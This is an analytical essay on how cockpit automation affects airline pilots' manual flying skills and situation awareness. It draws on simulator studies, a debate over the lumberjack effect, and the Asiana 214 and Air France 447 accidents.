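The pilots were more confident than their grades suggested. All 30 agreed, just over half of them strongly, that they could fly an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data. Yet about four in five agreed that their instrument skills had declined. Eighty percent strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, which seems inconsistent with their grades. The survey did not cover whether they followed the flight director when they did. If most did, they could fly by hand often and still be badly out of practice on raw data.

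Gillen reasonably assumes that the pilots once had these skills, since they had trained in them. It is less clear how much the skills had faded. People usually prepare for a certificate test, but these pilots had no briefing, so some of the shortfall might disappear after a few minutes of warming up.

One of Gillen's results also counts against the idea that practice maintains pilots' flying skills. In the same number of flying hours, a narrow-body pilot may make 12 to 15 landings and a wide-body pilot only two, but the two groups' grades did not differ significantly. With only 18 pilots in one group and 12 in the other, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The wide-body pilots also had more experience with older aircraft, which may have made up for fewer landings.

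### Recent practice and total experience

Larger studies have measured the effect of practice in more detail. Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline for a doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*. Each pilot flew a simulated approach and missed approach in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. An examiner graded the flying, and the simulator recorded the aircraft's path and the pilot's control movements.

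The examiners judged that 78 percent of the pilots flew to a desirable standard and 22 percent to a merely tolerable one. A second examiner independently graded 16 of the flights and almost always agreed on whether the pilot's flying was desirable or tolerable.

Total flying hours had no significant relation to any measure of performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month, which ranged from none to ten, held their speed more steadily on the approach and made smaller control movements. The correlation with speed variation was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in how steadily they held speed. Career hours on older, less automated airliners were related to how pilots moved the controls, but not to how accurately the aircraft flew.

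Of the 74 performance measures in Ebbatson's thesis, 12 were significantly related to recent practice, whereas chance alone would produce about four. All 12 relationships are in the same direction, and the speed result is the strongest, so the overall finding is probably real even if a few of the individual relationships are due to chance. The study may understate the effect, because every pilot had just passed a two-day proficiency check in the same simulator, which excluded very weak performances and gave everyone some practice.

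The largest of these studies, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), included 126 Airbus pilots from one European airline. The airline picked them at random, which avoids the problem that confident pilots may be more likely to volunteer. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) reanalysed the same flights and gives the make-up of the four groups. The figures are averages, and the landings include only those the pilot flew personally.

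| Group | Pilots | Age | Total flying hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 6 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 18 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 24 | 3.5 |

Short-haul and long-haul pilots flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in a simulator, in gusty wind and low cloud. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, and the pilots had to stay as close as possible to the runway's two radio beams. The short-haul pilots flew more accurately than the long-haul pilots. Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul predicted accuracy better than anything else the researchers measured, and recent practice predicted it better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years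 since flight school.

Comparing the four groups helps to separate the effects of practice and age. Short-haul captains are on average seven years older than long-haul first officers and left flight school longer ago, but they land about seven times as often. If age or time since training were the main cause, the short-haul captains should have been at a disadvantage.

Practice also seems to affect technique. When following the descent beam, 78 percent of short-haul pilots kept correcting small errors, compared with 57 percent of long-haul pilots, who more often left a steady error uncorrected. Pilots who mostly moved the sidestick in one direction at a time, as instructors recommend on these aircraft, stayed closer to the path than those who mixed roll and pitch.

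In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) checked whether the difference in accuracy was large enough to matter in practice by comparing pilots' largest errors with the limits for a licence test. Seven of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the limits, as did two of 30 short-haul first officers. The pilots came from the same research programme and probably overlap with the 126, so this is a second way of looking at the result rather than independent confirmation.

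### What a single test cannot separate

Pilots partly choose how much they fly by hand. Those in Ebbatson's study with many recent manual approaches may have disconnected the autopilot often because they were already good at flying without it. The analysis adjusts for total experience, so that cannot explain the link between recent practice and skill, but this existing ability still could.

Comparing long-haul with short-haul pilots largely avoids that problem, because long-haul pilots make few landings however keen they are. But the two groups also flew different aircraft. The long-haul pilots' A340 weighs more than four times as much as the short-haul pilots' A320, so some of the gap between the groups may come from the aircraft, even though Airbus designed them to handle alike.

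The first officers and captains had also trained differently, at least among the 57 pilots in the 2014 paper. The first officers' last two simulator sessions had reportedly included manual flying, while the captains' had focused more on decision-making. Some of the first officers' advantage may therefore have come from the simulator. If so, the case for more hand-flying with passengers aboard would be weaker, because airlines could give long-haul pilots the same sessions on the ground.

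Simulator tests can overstate or understate how well pilots fly. Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong and know that someone is watching, so Ebbatson thinks they probably fly better there than they would in a real emergency. But simulators also reproduce some movements poorly. Ebbatson's simulator was rather poor at reproducing sideways swings of the nose, which matter a great deal when one engine is shut down.

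Researchers could reduce most of these doubts by changing how much some pilots practice and testing everyone again later. Gan and Gan (2026) reviewed much of this research in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a paper on keeping people able to check work that machines normally check. They conclude that none of it isolates the effect of a change in practice on later unaided performance, or shows how long retraining takes to restore that performance. They propose recording how much people practice and testing them repeatedly.

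Medical researchers have come closer to such a test. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy at several hospitals that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found such a growth 28.4 percent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. Unlike the airline studies, this one compares performance over time, although the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

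### How often pilots would need to practise

An airline that wants to prevent decay needs to know how long a skill lasts. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, proposes simulator practice in basic hand-flying every three months, a yearly session on upsets and failures, exercises in navigating without a map, and hand-flying on suitable passenger flights. To justify the intervals, Leonidov, who works at the airline VietJet Air, uses a standard forgetting curve:

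*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × e^(−*λt*)

Here *R* is the level of skill, *t* is the number of months without practice and *λ* is the rate of decay. If thinking skills halve in four months, *λ* is about 0.17 per month, and they fall to 80 percent of their starting level, the minimum Leonidov accepts, in about 1.3 months. Hand control, with an assumed *λ* of 0.05 per month, takes about 4.5 months to fall that far.

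The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed rates, which have little evidence to support them. Leonidov credits Casner and colleagues with finding a 30 percent fall in thinking skills over four months, but their paper contains no such figure. The calculation then uses a 50 percent fall. With 30 percent, pilots could wait 2.5 months rather than 1.3.

The proposed schedule also does not follow from the curve. By Leonidov's figures, thinking skills would drop to 59 percent in the three months between simulator sessions, and the programme relies on the other exercises and everyday flying to make up the difference. Leonidov acknowledges that nobody has tested the programme. But its emphasis on navigation and diagnosis as well as steering fits the evidence, and an airline that tried it could start by measuring the decay rates in its own pilots.

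### From weaker skills to accidents

The larger studies used different methods but agree that recent practice predicts how accurately pilots fly by hand. Nobody has shown how many accidents result when that accuracy declines. A pilot who strays outside licence limits on an approach can usually climb away and try again, as the pilots in Casner's simulator did. In the inequality from the first section, the benefit of practice depends on *d*, the amount by which a limit on automation lowers the chance that a takeover ends in an accident, and none of these experiments measured it.

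Accident records give at best a rough indication of skill decay. Leonidov counted 73 accidents and incidents between 2010 and 2024 in which airliners went out of control, and classed 41 (56 percent) as involving poor manual flying, late recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or wrong control inputs. Inattention can delay recognition and surprise can cause wrong inputs, so even a pilot in good practice might have made some of these mistakes. The count also does not separate pilots whose skills had faded from pilots who were never very good, like the captain in the 1994 crash near Columbus.

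Pilots' own reports do not show a clear effect either. In *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes compared reports that airline pilots had sent to NASA about unstable approaches flown by hand, and found no significant difference between pilots of aircraft with traditional flight decks and pilots of highly automated ones. But pilots choose which events to report, and the reports do not record how many hand-flown approaches went well, so the comparison could have missed a real difference in risk.

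## How monitoring weakens a pilot's awareness

A well-practiced pilot can still be poorly prepared to take over, because flying well also depends on what psychologists call situation awareness, which means knowing what the aircraft is doing, understanding why, and anticipating what it will do next. Pilots can lose this awareness within a minute, even on a day when they have already flown a leg by hand, whereas their skill fades over months. Someone is "out of the loop" when they supervise a system without controlling it and have lost track of what it is doing.

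One cause is a lack of feedback. Suppose fuel drains faster from one wing than the other. A pilot flying by hand feels the aircraft lean and has to make a steadily larger correction to keep it level. An autopilot makes the same correction silently, and the attitude indicator shows level wings until the autopilot can no longer correct enough. The autopilot may then disconnect, and the pilot has to take over the aircraft just as they discover the problem.

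### Complacency

Checking a reliable system is nearly always a waste of effort. Suppose, for illustration, that an autothrottle goes wrong once in 10,000 flying hours and a pilot checks the speed every ten seconds. The pilot will make 3.6 million checks for every failure, and nearly all of them will find nothing wrong.

Psychologists use the term "complacency" for the habit of checking automation too little. A related error, automation bias, is accepting what an automated system displays or recommends despite evidence against it. The crew of Qantas 32 avoided automation bias when they stopped transferring fuel, even though the procedure on their display called for the transfer.

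Complacency can develop quickly. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a PC. In four half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching its misses.

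Some automation routines in the constant-reliability condition missed many malfunctions throughout, so complacency may not require high reliability. Changes in reliability seem to have kept people checking the automation.

When participants only had to monitor, they caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. They could evidently see the malfunctions but looked less often when they had other work. The pilot monitoring also has other work, including talking to controllers, reading checklists and setting the flaps.

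The experiment can't show what happens in the eighth hour of a night flight, when the problem may be having too little to do. The automation also failed far more often in the experiment than it does on an airliner, so real pilots have even less reason to expect a failure. But they also have alarms and a colleague, and their own lives are at stake.

Pilots may not be able to monitor automation reliably just by trying harder. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, report that diligence, distraction and daydreaming all led to failures in a practical monitoring task. A UC Santa Barbara article about the study, *Mission Impossible?*, says that people may be inherently bad at watching computers work, and that careful selection and training are unlikely to make them better. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is impossible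 in principle, but this is equally true when a pilot flies by hand, so it does not show that hand flying would keep the pilot more aware.

### What pilots think about while the automation flies

Automation also gives pilots time to think. In an earlier experiment, *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), Casner and Schooler studied how pilots use that time. Previous work had given the researchers reason for concern. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people using automation failed to answer basic questions about their situation, and in a 2005 experiment by Casner, some pilots did not know where they were.

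Eighteen Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulated arrival into New York's Kennedy airport. They had to cross one point at 16,000 feet and a later one at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. They could let the flight management system plan and fly the descent, or decide for themselves when to start down and dial in each altitude and speed. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, another part of the flight, such as which approach they might get, or something unrelated, such as dinner.

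| Who planned the descent | Answers | Task at hand | Other thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Flight management system | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |

With more automation, pilots spent more of their time thinking ahead, as supporters of automation hope. Their minds did not wander noticeably more. Wandering depended on how well the flight was going. When pilots were on course to meet the required altitude and speed, 21 percent of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with only 7 percent when they were about to miss those targets. The share was highest, at 25 percent, when neither pilot was operating the automation's controls.

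This result counts against the claim that more automation always means less awareness, but only for the two levels that Casner and Schooler compared. The autopilot was steering in both, so the result is weak evidence about manual flight. Pilots also chose the level themselves, and may have chosen the higher one when they had time to spare. There were only 24 answers at the lower level, so a moderate difference in mind wandering could easily have gone undetected. Being asked about their thoughts every two minutes probably also kept pilots more attentive than they would be on an ordinary flight.

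Some mind-wandering may do little harm if pilots pay more attention once they see trouble. The risk is greatest when something has gone wrong but the instruments still look normal at a glance.

### Modes that change unnoticed

Mode confusion is a loss of awareness in which a pilot believes the automation is pursuing one target when it is pursuing another, or none. The problem dates back to at least 1996, when an FAA team found weaknesses in how crews managed automation and maintained situation awareness, according to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group.

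A mode can change because a pilot presses a button, because the aircraft reaches a target, or because a sensor fails. On the Turkish Airlines flight that crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, a faulty radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, put the autothrottle into "retard" mode while the aircraft was still well above the runway. This mode closes the throttles for landing.

The same fault had occurred on two of that aircraft's flights in the previous 48 hours, according to *The Human to Engine Interface* on Code7700, a reference site for pilots. Both earlier crews noticed the mode display and the falling speed, disconnected the autothrottle and landed safely. On the third flight, the captain was training a new first officer, the approach was rushed, and a third pilot was there as a safety observer. None of them reacted until the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to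 warn of a stall, went off, too late for them to recover.

Boeing had known that this could happen and had reasoned that cues in the cockpit gave crews enough warning. They did for two of the three crews, but the third had little attention to spare for them.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, approached San Francisco in good visibility. A captain new to the 777 was flying, an instructor on a first flight in that role was monitoring, and a relief first officer was observing. The radio beam that marks the descent path was out of service. According to *Operational Factors*, an NTSB presentation to its board, outside the simulator the captain had never flown a visual approach without the beam, and felt stressed about doing so.

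The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes the flight's approach to the runway, and Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reproduces fuller extracts. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. To lose height faster, the captain selected flight level change, a mode in which the automation climbs or descends to the altitude set on the panel. The captain had already set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the automation began a climb.

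About three seconds later, the captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. On the 777, overriding the levers in this mode switches the autothrottle to HOLD mode. The motors that move the levers then have no power, and the autothrottle controls neither thrust nor speed. "HOLD" appeared at the top of each pilot's main display, with a green box around it for ten seconds. None of the three pilots remembered seeing the change.

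In HOLD mode, the autothrottle did not maintain the selected speed, take over again once a pilot let go of the levers, or add full power if the aircraft became too slow. The captain believed it would do all three whenever it was on. The Airbus A320, which the captain had flown before, does add full power automatically when it becomes too slow.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
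|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1,300 | 165 | The captain sets a target of 137 knots, five seconds after the change to HOLD |
| 55 | 1,000 | 151 | The aircraft is still above the correct path and descending steeply |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | The speed reaches the target and keeps falling |
| 26 | 331 | 130 | The aircraft is now slightly below the correct path |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | Four red lights beside the runway show that the aircraft is much too low |
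| 11 | 124 | 114 | A caution alert sounds |
| 7 | 90 | 110 | The instructor pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 0 | – | 106 | The aircraft hits the seawall |

(The 132 knots that Strauch gives as the selected speed was the reference landing speed. The crew had selected 137.)

At 500 feet, the aircraft was at exactly its target speed and only slightly above the right path, but it could not stay that way for long because the engines were at idle and it was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. A pilot who glanced only at the speed and path would have seen a good approach. The crew may have known the speed, but they failed to anticipate how it would change. Asiana's rules required them to abandon the landing at this point, but according to industry figures that the NTSB cites, crews continue about 97 percent of unstable approaches to landing.

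The instructor recalled noticing a speed of about 120 knots at around 200 feet and thinking that the autothrottle was not working. Nobody added thrust for roughly another ten seconds, a delay that the NTSB put down to surprise, unclear roles and poor communication. Boeing had designed the low-speed alert to prevent stalls in cruise, and it did not sound until the aircraft could probably no longer climb away.

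### What the crew missed and why

The NTSB gave four reasons why the crew of Asiana 214 monitored their speed poorly: expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Expectancy means that they expected the autothrottle to control speed, so they did not look for signs that it had stopped. The pilots were busy rather than bored, because they had to lose height and speed at the same time. Test pilots from Boeing and the FAA who started from the same point in a simulator could not stabilise the approach by 500 feet without descending faster than Asiana allowed. The instructor was probably dealing with the flaps when the captain changed the mode without announcing it.

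Closer monitoring would also have been of limited use to a pilot who misunderstood HOLD. When the investigators described the sequence to other Asiana pilots, one instructor said the autothrottle would still control speed, another did not know, and two gave the right answer. In a separate statement reproduced by Albright, NTSB member Robert Sumwalt recounts that an FAA test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 was alarmed in 2010 when a Boeing 787 did not maintain speed in this mode. The 787 has much the same autothrottle logic as the 777. Asiana's chief pilot said the aircraft's manual explained this but the airline's course left it out. The NTSB judged both the manual and the training inadequate, and asked the FAA to require better instruction on autothrottle modes.

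The accident is not a clear example of too much automation, since the captain was steering by hand. The danger arose because the autothrottle was on but not controlling speed, while the crew relied on it to do so. If it had been off altogether, the crew would have known that speed was their responsibility, and in its speed mode it would have held 137 knots.

The autothrottle stayed in the same mode because of a small slip. On some approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. With the autopilot also off, this would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode, but the instructor switched off only the captain's flight director.

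The NTSB nevertheless concluded that more hand flying in training would most likely have helped the captain notice the falling speed and add power. One reason to believe this is that holding the nose up required an increasing pull. Below 170 knots, the captain did not adjust the trim, which would have relieved that force. A pilot used to flying the 777 by hand might have recognised the increasing pull as a sign of lost speed. Practice and awareness overlap here, because practised pilots know what a cue means as well as how to respond to it.

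### Whether more automation makes failures worse

These accidents suggest that, in general, more automation improves performance while it works but makes matters worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 18 studies that had varied the degree of automation (DOA), meaning how much of a task the system performed. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises the results. With more automation, people did better in routine conditions and had a lower workload, but they had less situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed.

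How much automation weakens monitoring may depend on how much of the job the person keeps. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control of a weapons task with two levels of automation. At the partial level, the computer found and identified the target and the person decided whether to fire. People responded faster on the monitoring part of the task with partial automation than with full automation, and their tracking was less accurate under manual control than at either level of automation. Partial automation thus kept some of the benefit of automation with less harm to monitoring, at least on this task.

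The meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex work, a weakness it acknowledges. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning had already questioned whether the existing data could guide the design of systems for such work. They then looked for the trade-off among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and reported the results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020).

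The operators ran test procedures on a pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three levels of automation. More automation did not make them significantly worse at handling a failure, and their measured situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the model. A valve failed to close, but the computer that helped operators manage faults kept working, so it would naturally have helped them. The questions in the awareness test were also about the importance of various readings, which an expert might know without looking, rather than their current values. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefit of automation with its drawbacks. With eight crews in each condition, it may have been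 too small to detect a difference. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

Three of the reply's four authors had also written the original meta-analysis, so they were defending their own model, but their point about the valve is strong. It also suggests that the two sides were partly studying different things. When an engine bursts and the autopilot keeps flying, as on Qantas 32, the automation is like the nuclear plant's support system and can free the crew to deal with the fault. The lumberjack effect is the relevant prediction when the automation itself fails, as when an autothrottle silently stops controlling speed. The nuclear experiment provides some evidence about the first situation and hardly any about the second. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider it an open question whether the model applies to complex real work.

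Even a strong lumberjack effect would not automatically justify a limit. It would increase *d* in the inequality from the first section, the amount by which a limit makes takeovers safer. But it would also increase *c*, the risk that the limit adds to an average flight, because the limit would give up more of the routine performance that automation improves.

Flying is already so safe that more automation may prevent very few accidents on normal flights. If additional automation fails on one flight in 10,000 and prevents one accident in every ten million normal flights, it does more harm than good if it raises the chance that a failure ends in a crash by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The laboratory studies measured awareness and task performance, not crashes, so they can't show whether the increase on an airliner would exceed that threshold.

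## What happens when a pilot must take over suddenly

A takeover is hardest when it comes without warning. The pilot then has five things to do, usually within seconds:

1. Notice that something has changed. An alarm makes this easy, but a pilot can miss a silent mode change, as on Asiana 214.
2. Identify what the automation was doing and why it stopped. A pilot who does not know how much thrust or control it was applying cannot tell what the aircraft will do next.
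3. Choose an action. The pilot may pick a response that suits a different problem.
4. Control the aircraft. The pilot may move the controls too far, too late or the wrong way.
5. Check the result. Misleading instruments can make a wrong action look right.

When an autopilot disconnects, the pilot flying should steady the aircraft before looking for the cause. The time needed to respond depends partly on how the pilot chooses an action, according to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigation of Air France 447. A drilled reflex to a specific signal is quick. Applying a rule takes longer because the pilot must recognise which rule fits. Working out a response from general knowledge is slowest because the pilot may have to replace their understanding of the situation.

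### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud alarm. The body tenses, the heart speeds up and the stimulus briefly takes over the person's attention. Surprise is the reaction to an event that does not match what the person expected. A pilot who finds the speed 15 knots too low may be surprised without being startled.

*Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* (2024) notes that most surprises in aviation do no harm. They become dangerous when the cues conflict and the pilot cannot find a new explanation that fits them. Psychologists call the search for that explanation reframing. The startle reflex soon passes, but a pilot who cannot reframe may stay confused for as long as the cues conflict.

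### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009 an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people aboard. Around 02:02 UTC the captain went to rest, leaving two first officers at the controls. They were cruising at 35,000 feet in cloud and light turbulence when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

| Time (UTC) | Since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 0 s | The autopilot disconnects and the aircraft rolls right. The pilot flying takes control and pulls the nose up |
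| 02:10:10 | 5 s | The stall warning sounds briefly, and again about three seconds later |
| 02:10:16 | 11 s | The pilot monitoring says that they have lost the speeds |
| 02:10:36 | 31 s | The left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft is at about 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 02:10:51 | 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The pilot flying selects full thrust and again pulls the nose up |
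| About 02:11:06 | 1 min 1 s | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots |
| 02:11:42 | 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling through about 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning soon stops |
| About 02:12:17 | 2 min 12 s | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again |
| 02:14:17 | 4 min 12 s | The ground-proximity warnings begin |
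| 02:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the ocean, killing everyone aboard |

When the speed readings failed, the flight control computers switched from normal law to alternate law. A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Alternate law no longer protected the aircraft against a stall. It also changed how the aircraft responded in roll, but hardly affected its response in pitch. The pilot flying moved the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go, trying to level the wings, and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft then climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed until it stalled.

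To recover, the crew had to lower the nose, but the stall warning discouraged them from doing so. The computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, which silenced the warning while the aircraft was deeply stalled. Lowering the nose made the readings valid and set the warning off again. At least twice, the pilot flying responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped. This made the fifth step, checking the result, misleading, because lowering the nose seemed to cause the problem and pulling back seemed to fix it.

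The BEA also simulated the first minute without pilot input. The aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The loss of airspeed data was therefore not an immediate danger in itself. The pilot's response used up most of the time the crew had to diagnose the problem.

### How the investigators explained the accident

The probes that started the sequence exceeded the certification standards, but those standards did not account for the ice crystals found at high altitude. Airbus, Air France and regulators knew that such probes could ice up. Air France had fitted a newer model to the first of its aircraft on 30 May, two days before the accident. The European regulator, EASA, had reviewed the problem and decided not to require the change.

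The displays then made the problem harder to diagnose. The computers had detected a drop in speed typical of blocked probes, but they showed the crew only its consequences, such as the loss of the autothrottle and the change of control law. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, so the pilots may not have registered the stall warning, which had no dedicated visual signal. The flight director's bars disappeared and came back several times, at one point with a command to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow them.

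Neither first officer had practised flying by hand or using the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, knowing that the warning was coming. The margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller at cruising altitude.

Crew coordination also broke down. The captain had implicitly put the less experienced first officer in charge, but the other first officer soon took the lead. The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying to descend, but gave no target pitch or altitude. The pilot monitoring then went back to the fault messages and to calling the captain. The pilot flying never explained the climb, and on this aircraft one pilot cannot easily see how the other is moving the sidestick.

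French courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were criminally responsible for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. In 2023 a court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter because it found "no indisputable link of causality" between their errors and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeals court convicted them and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court. The conviction concerns legal fault and does not establish how much each factor contributed to the crash.

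### Whether automation had eroded the crew's skill

The Air France 447 accident gives some support to the claim that automation erodes flying skill, though commentators often cite it as proof. The BEA called the first nose-up inputs abrupt and excessive. The pilot flying had made one landing in the previous 30 days and the pilot monitoring two, about as many as the long-haul pilots who flew less accurately in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study. An internal Air France review had also found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly.

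But the first officers had never trained to hand-fly an airliner at that altitude, so they had no such skill to lose. Automation may instead have contributed by removing any routine occasion to learn it. Regular hand-flown approaches would not have taught it, because the aircraft handles differently in thin air and the crew would still have been practising in normal law.

Recognising a stall is different, because pilots learn about stalls in basic training. The pilot flying also held a glider licence, and glider pilots normally practise stalls by hand. That knowledge may have faded, or the pilot may have retained it but failed to connect it with an airliner at 38,000 feet. The records do not show which happened. The accident also does not fully fit the finding by Casner and colleagues that hand-flying skills last better than thinking skills, because this crew had trouble with both.

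The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which other crews flying A330s or closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, but every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Apart from deliberate descents, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. The sample leaves out events with too little data, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, but it shows that pilots used to similar automation could keep control.

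Those crews still had trouble diagnosing the problem. None appears to have used the memorised procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and crews who noticed such warnings often took them for false alarms. The accident crew handled the aircraft in an unusual way, but other crews also failed to diagnose the problem. This suggests that better displays and practice at recognising failures would help more crews than extra hand flying would.

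### Training for the unexpected

Airline pilots regularly rehearse emergencies, but they usually know which one is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested whether the skill carries over to emergencies pilots don't expect. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that airlines must train for: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure at take-off. Each pilot faced all three both in their familiar training form and unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely.

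Because the same pilots did both versions, differences in ability cannot explain the result. They knew what to do and could do it, so they must have had trouble recognising the situation and choosing the response. Routine checks hardly test those steps when pilots know in advance which emergency is coming.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect in 20 airline pilots who each recovered from a simulated stall twice, once expecting it and once not. The pilots had more difficulty following the recovery procedure when surprised. In an interview with PsyPost (2018), Landman called skills that pilots have practised only in predictable scenarios "brittle", but said the study had not shown how to train for surprise.

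The Dutch group addressed that question in a later experiment. According to Inside Science, the researchers told one set of pilots which control problems they would face and let the other set work the problems out as they happened. The second set did better in a surprising test afterwards, but the two sets did about equally well in tests without a surprise. Unpredictable practice therefore seems to have improved the pilots' ability to apply what they knew rather than their general flying.

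Gillen, whose raw-data tests found pilots below the certificate standard, later ran a larger trial with 40 two-pilot crews. Some of the crews first received training, which the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit safety organisation, describes as a briefing and an hour in the simulator. Each crew then flew either a low-altitude or a high-altitude emergency, and the trained crews flew significantly better. An hour of simulator training costs little by airline standards, but the crews were tested soon after the lesson, so the trial cannot show whether the benefit lasts until an emergency years later.

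Other researchers teach pilots a short routine for regaining composure. In a study published by EASA, 40 volunteer pilots from the Dutch airline KLM took a course designed to fit an ordinary recurrent training session, and their behaviour was rated in simulator scenarios. *Pilot evaluations of a non-verbal startle and surprise management method* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2019) reports what airline pilots thought of such a method. Pilots' opinions can show whether they would use it, but not whether it prevents accidents. Pausing to regain composure also takes time, which pilots have in a stable cruise but may not have close to the ground.

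Cristian Mandu, an airline captain and doctoral researcher, wants pilots' first response to be automatic. Halldale's *The Missing Pillar*, a conference report from November 2026, cites his observation that pilots recover faster from a shock when the emergency has a memory item, a short procedure they know by heart. He proposes a universal memory item for emergencies that lack one. Unreliable airspeed, the emergency on Air France 447, already had memory items, but neither that crew nor the 13 earlier crews appear to have used them. With a universal item, pilots would not have to identify the failure first, but they would still have to recognise that they needed the item.

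### Giving the pilot enough time

A pilot is a useful backup only if the time available, *A*, exceeds the time needed to complete all five steps, *N*. Training can reduce *N*, and designers can reduce *N* or increase *A*.

*N* varies between pilots and between occasions, and a pilot who has just woken up needs longer, so an average is a poor basis for design. Suppose half of pilots need more than 10 seconds and one in ten needs more than 30. If the aircraft allows 20 seconds, the average may be within that limit, but between 10 and 50 percent of takeovers will still come too late. The BEA noted that designers expected crews to react to a stall warning within a few seconds, but the crew of Air France 447 did not respond correctly in 54 seconds. Boeing's assumptions about reaction time were also a factor in the 737 MAX accidents.

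Early warning increases *A*. If a fuel imbalance uses up another 2 percent of the autopilot's control range every minute, an alert at 50 percent gives the crew 25 minutes to respond, whereas an alert at the limit gives them none. Blocked speed probes allow far less notice, since the readings on Air France 447 failed within seconds. In some of the 13 earlier cases, however, the measured air temperature started to rise before the speed readings went wrong, so a warning based on temperature might be possible. It would have to be reliable, because crews learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

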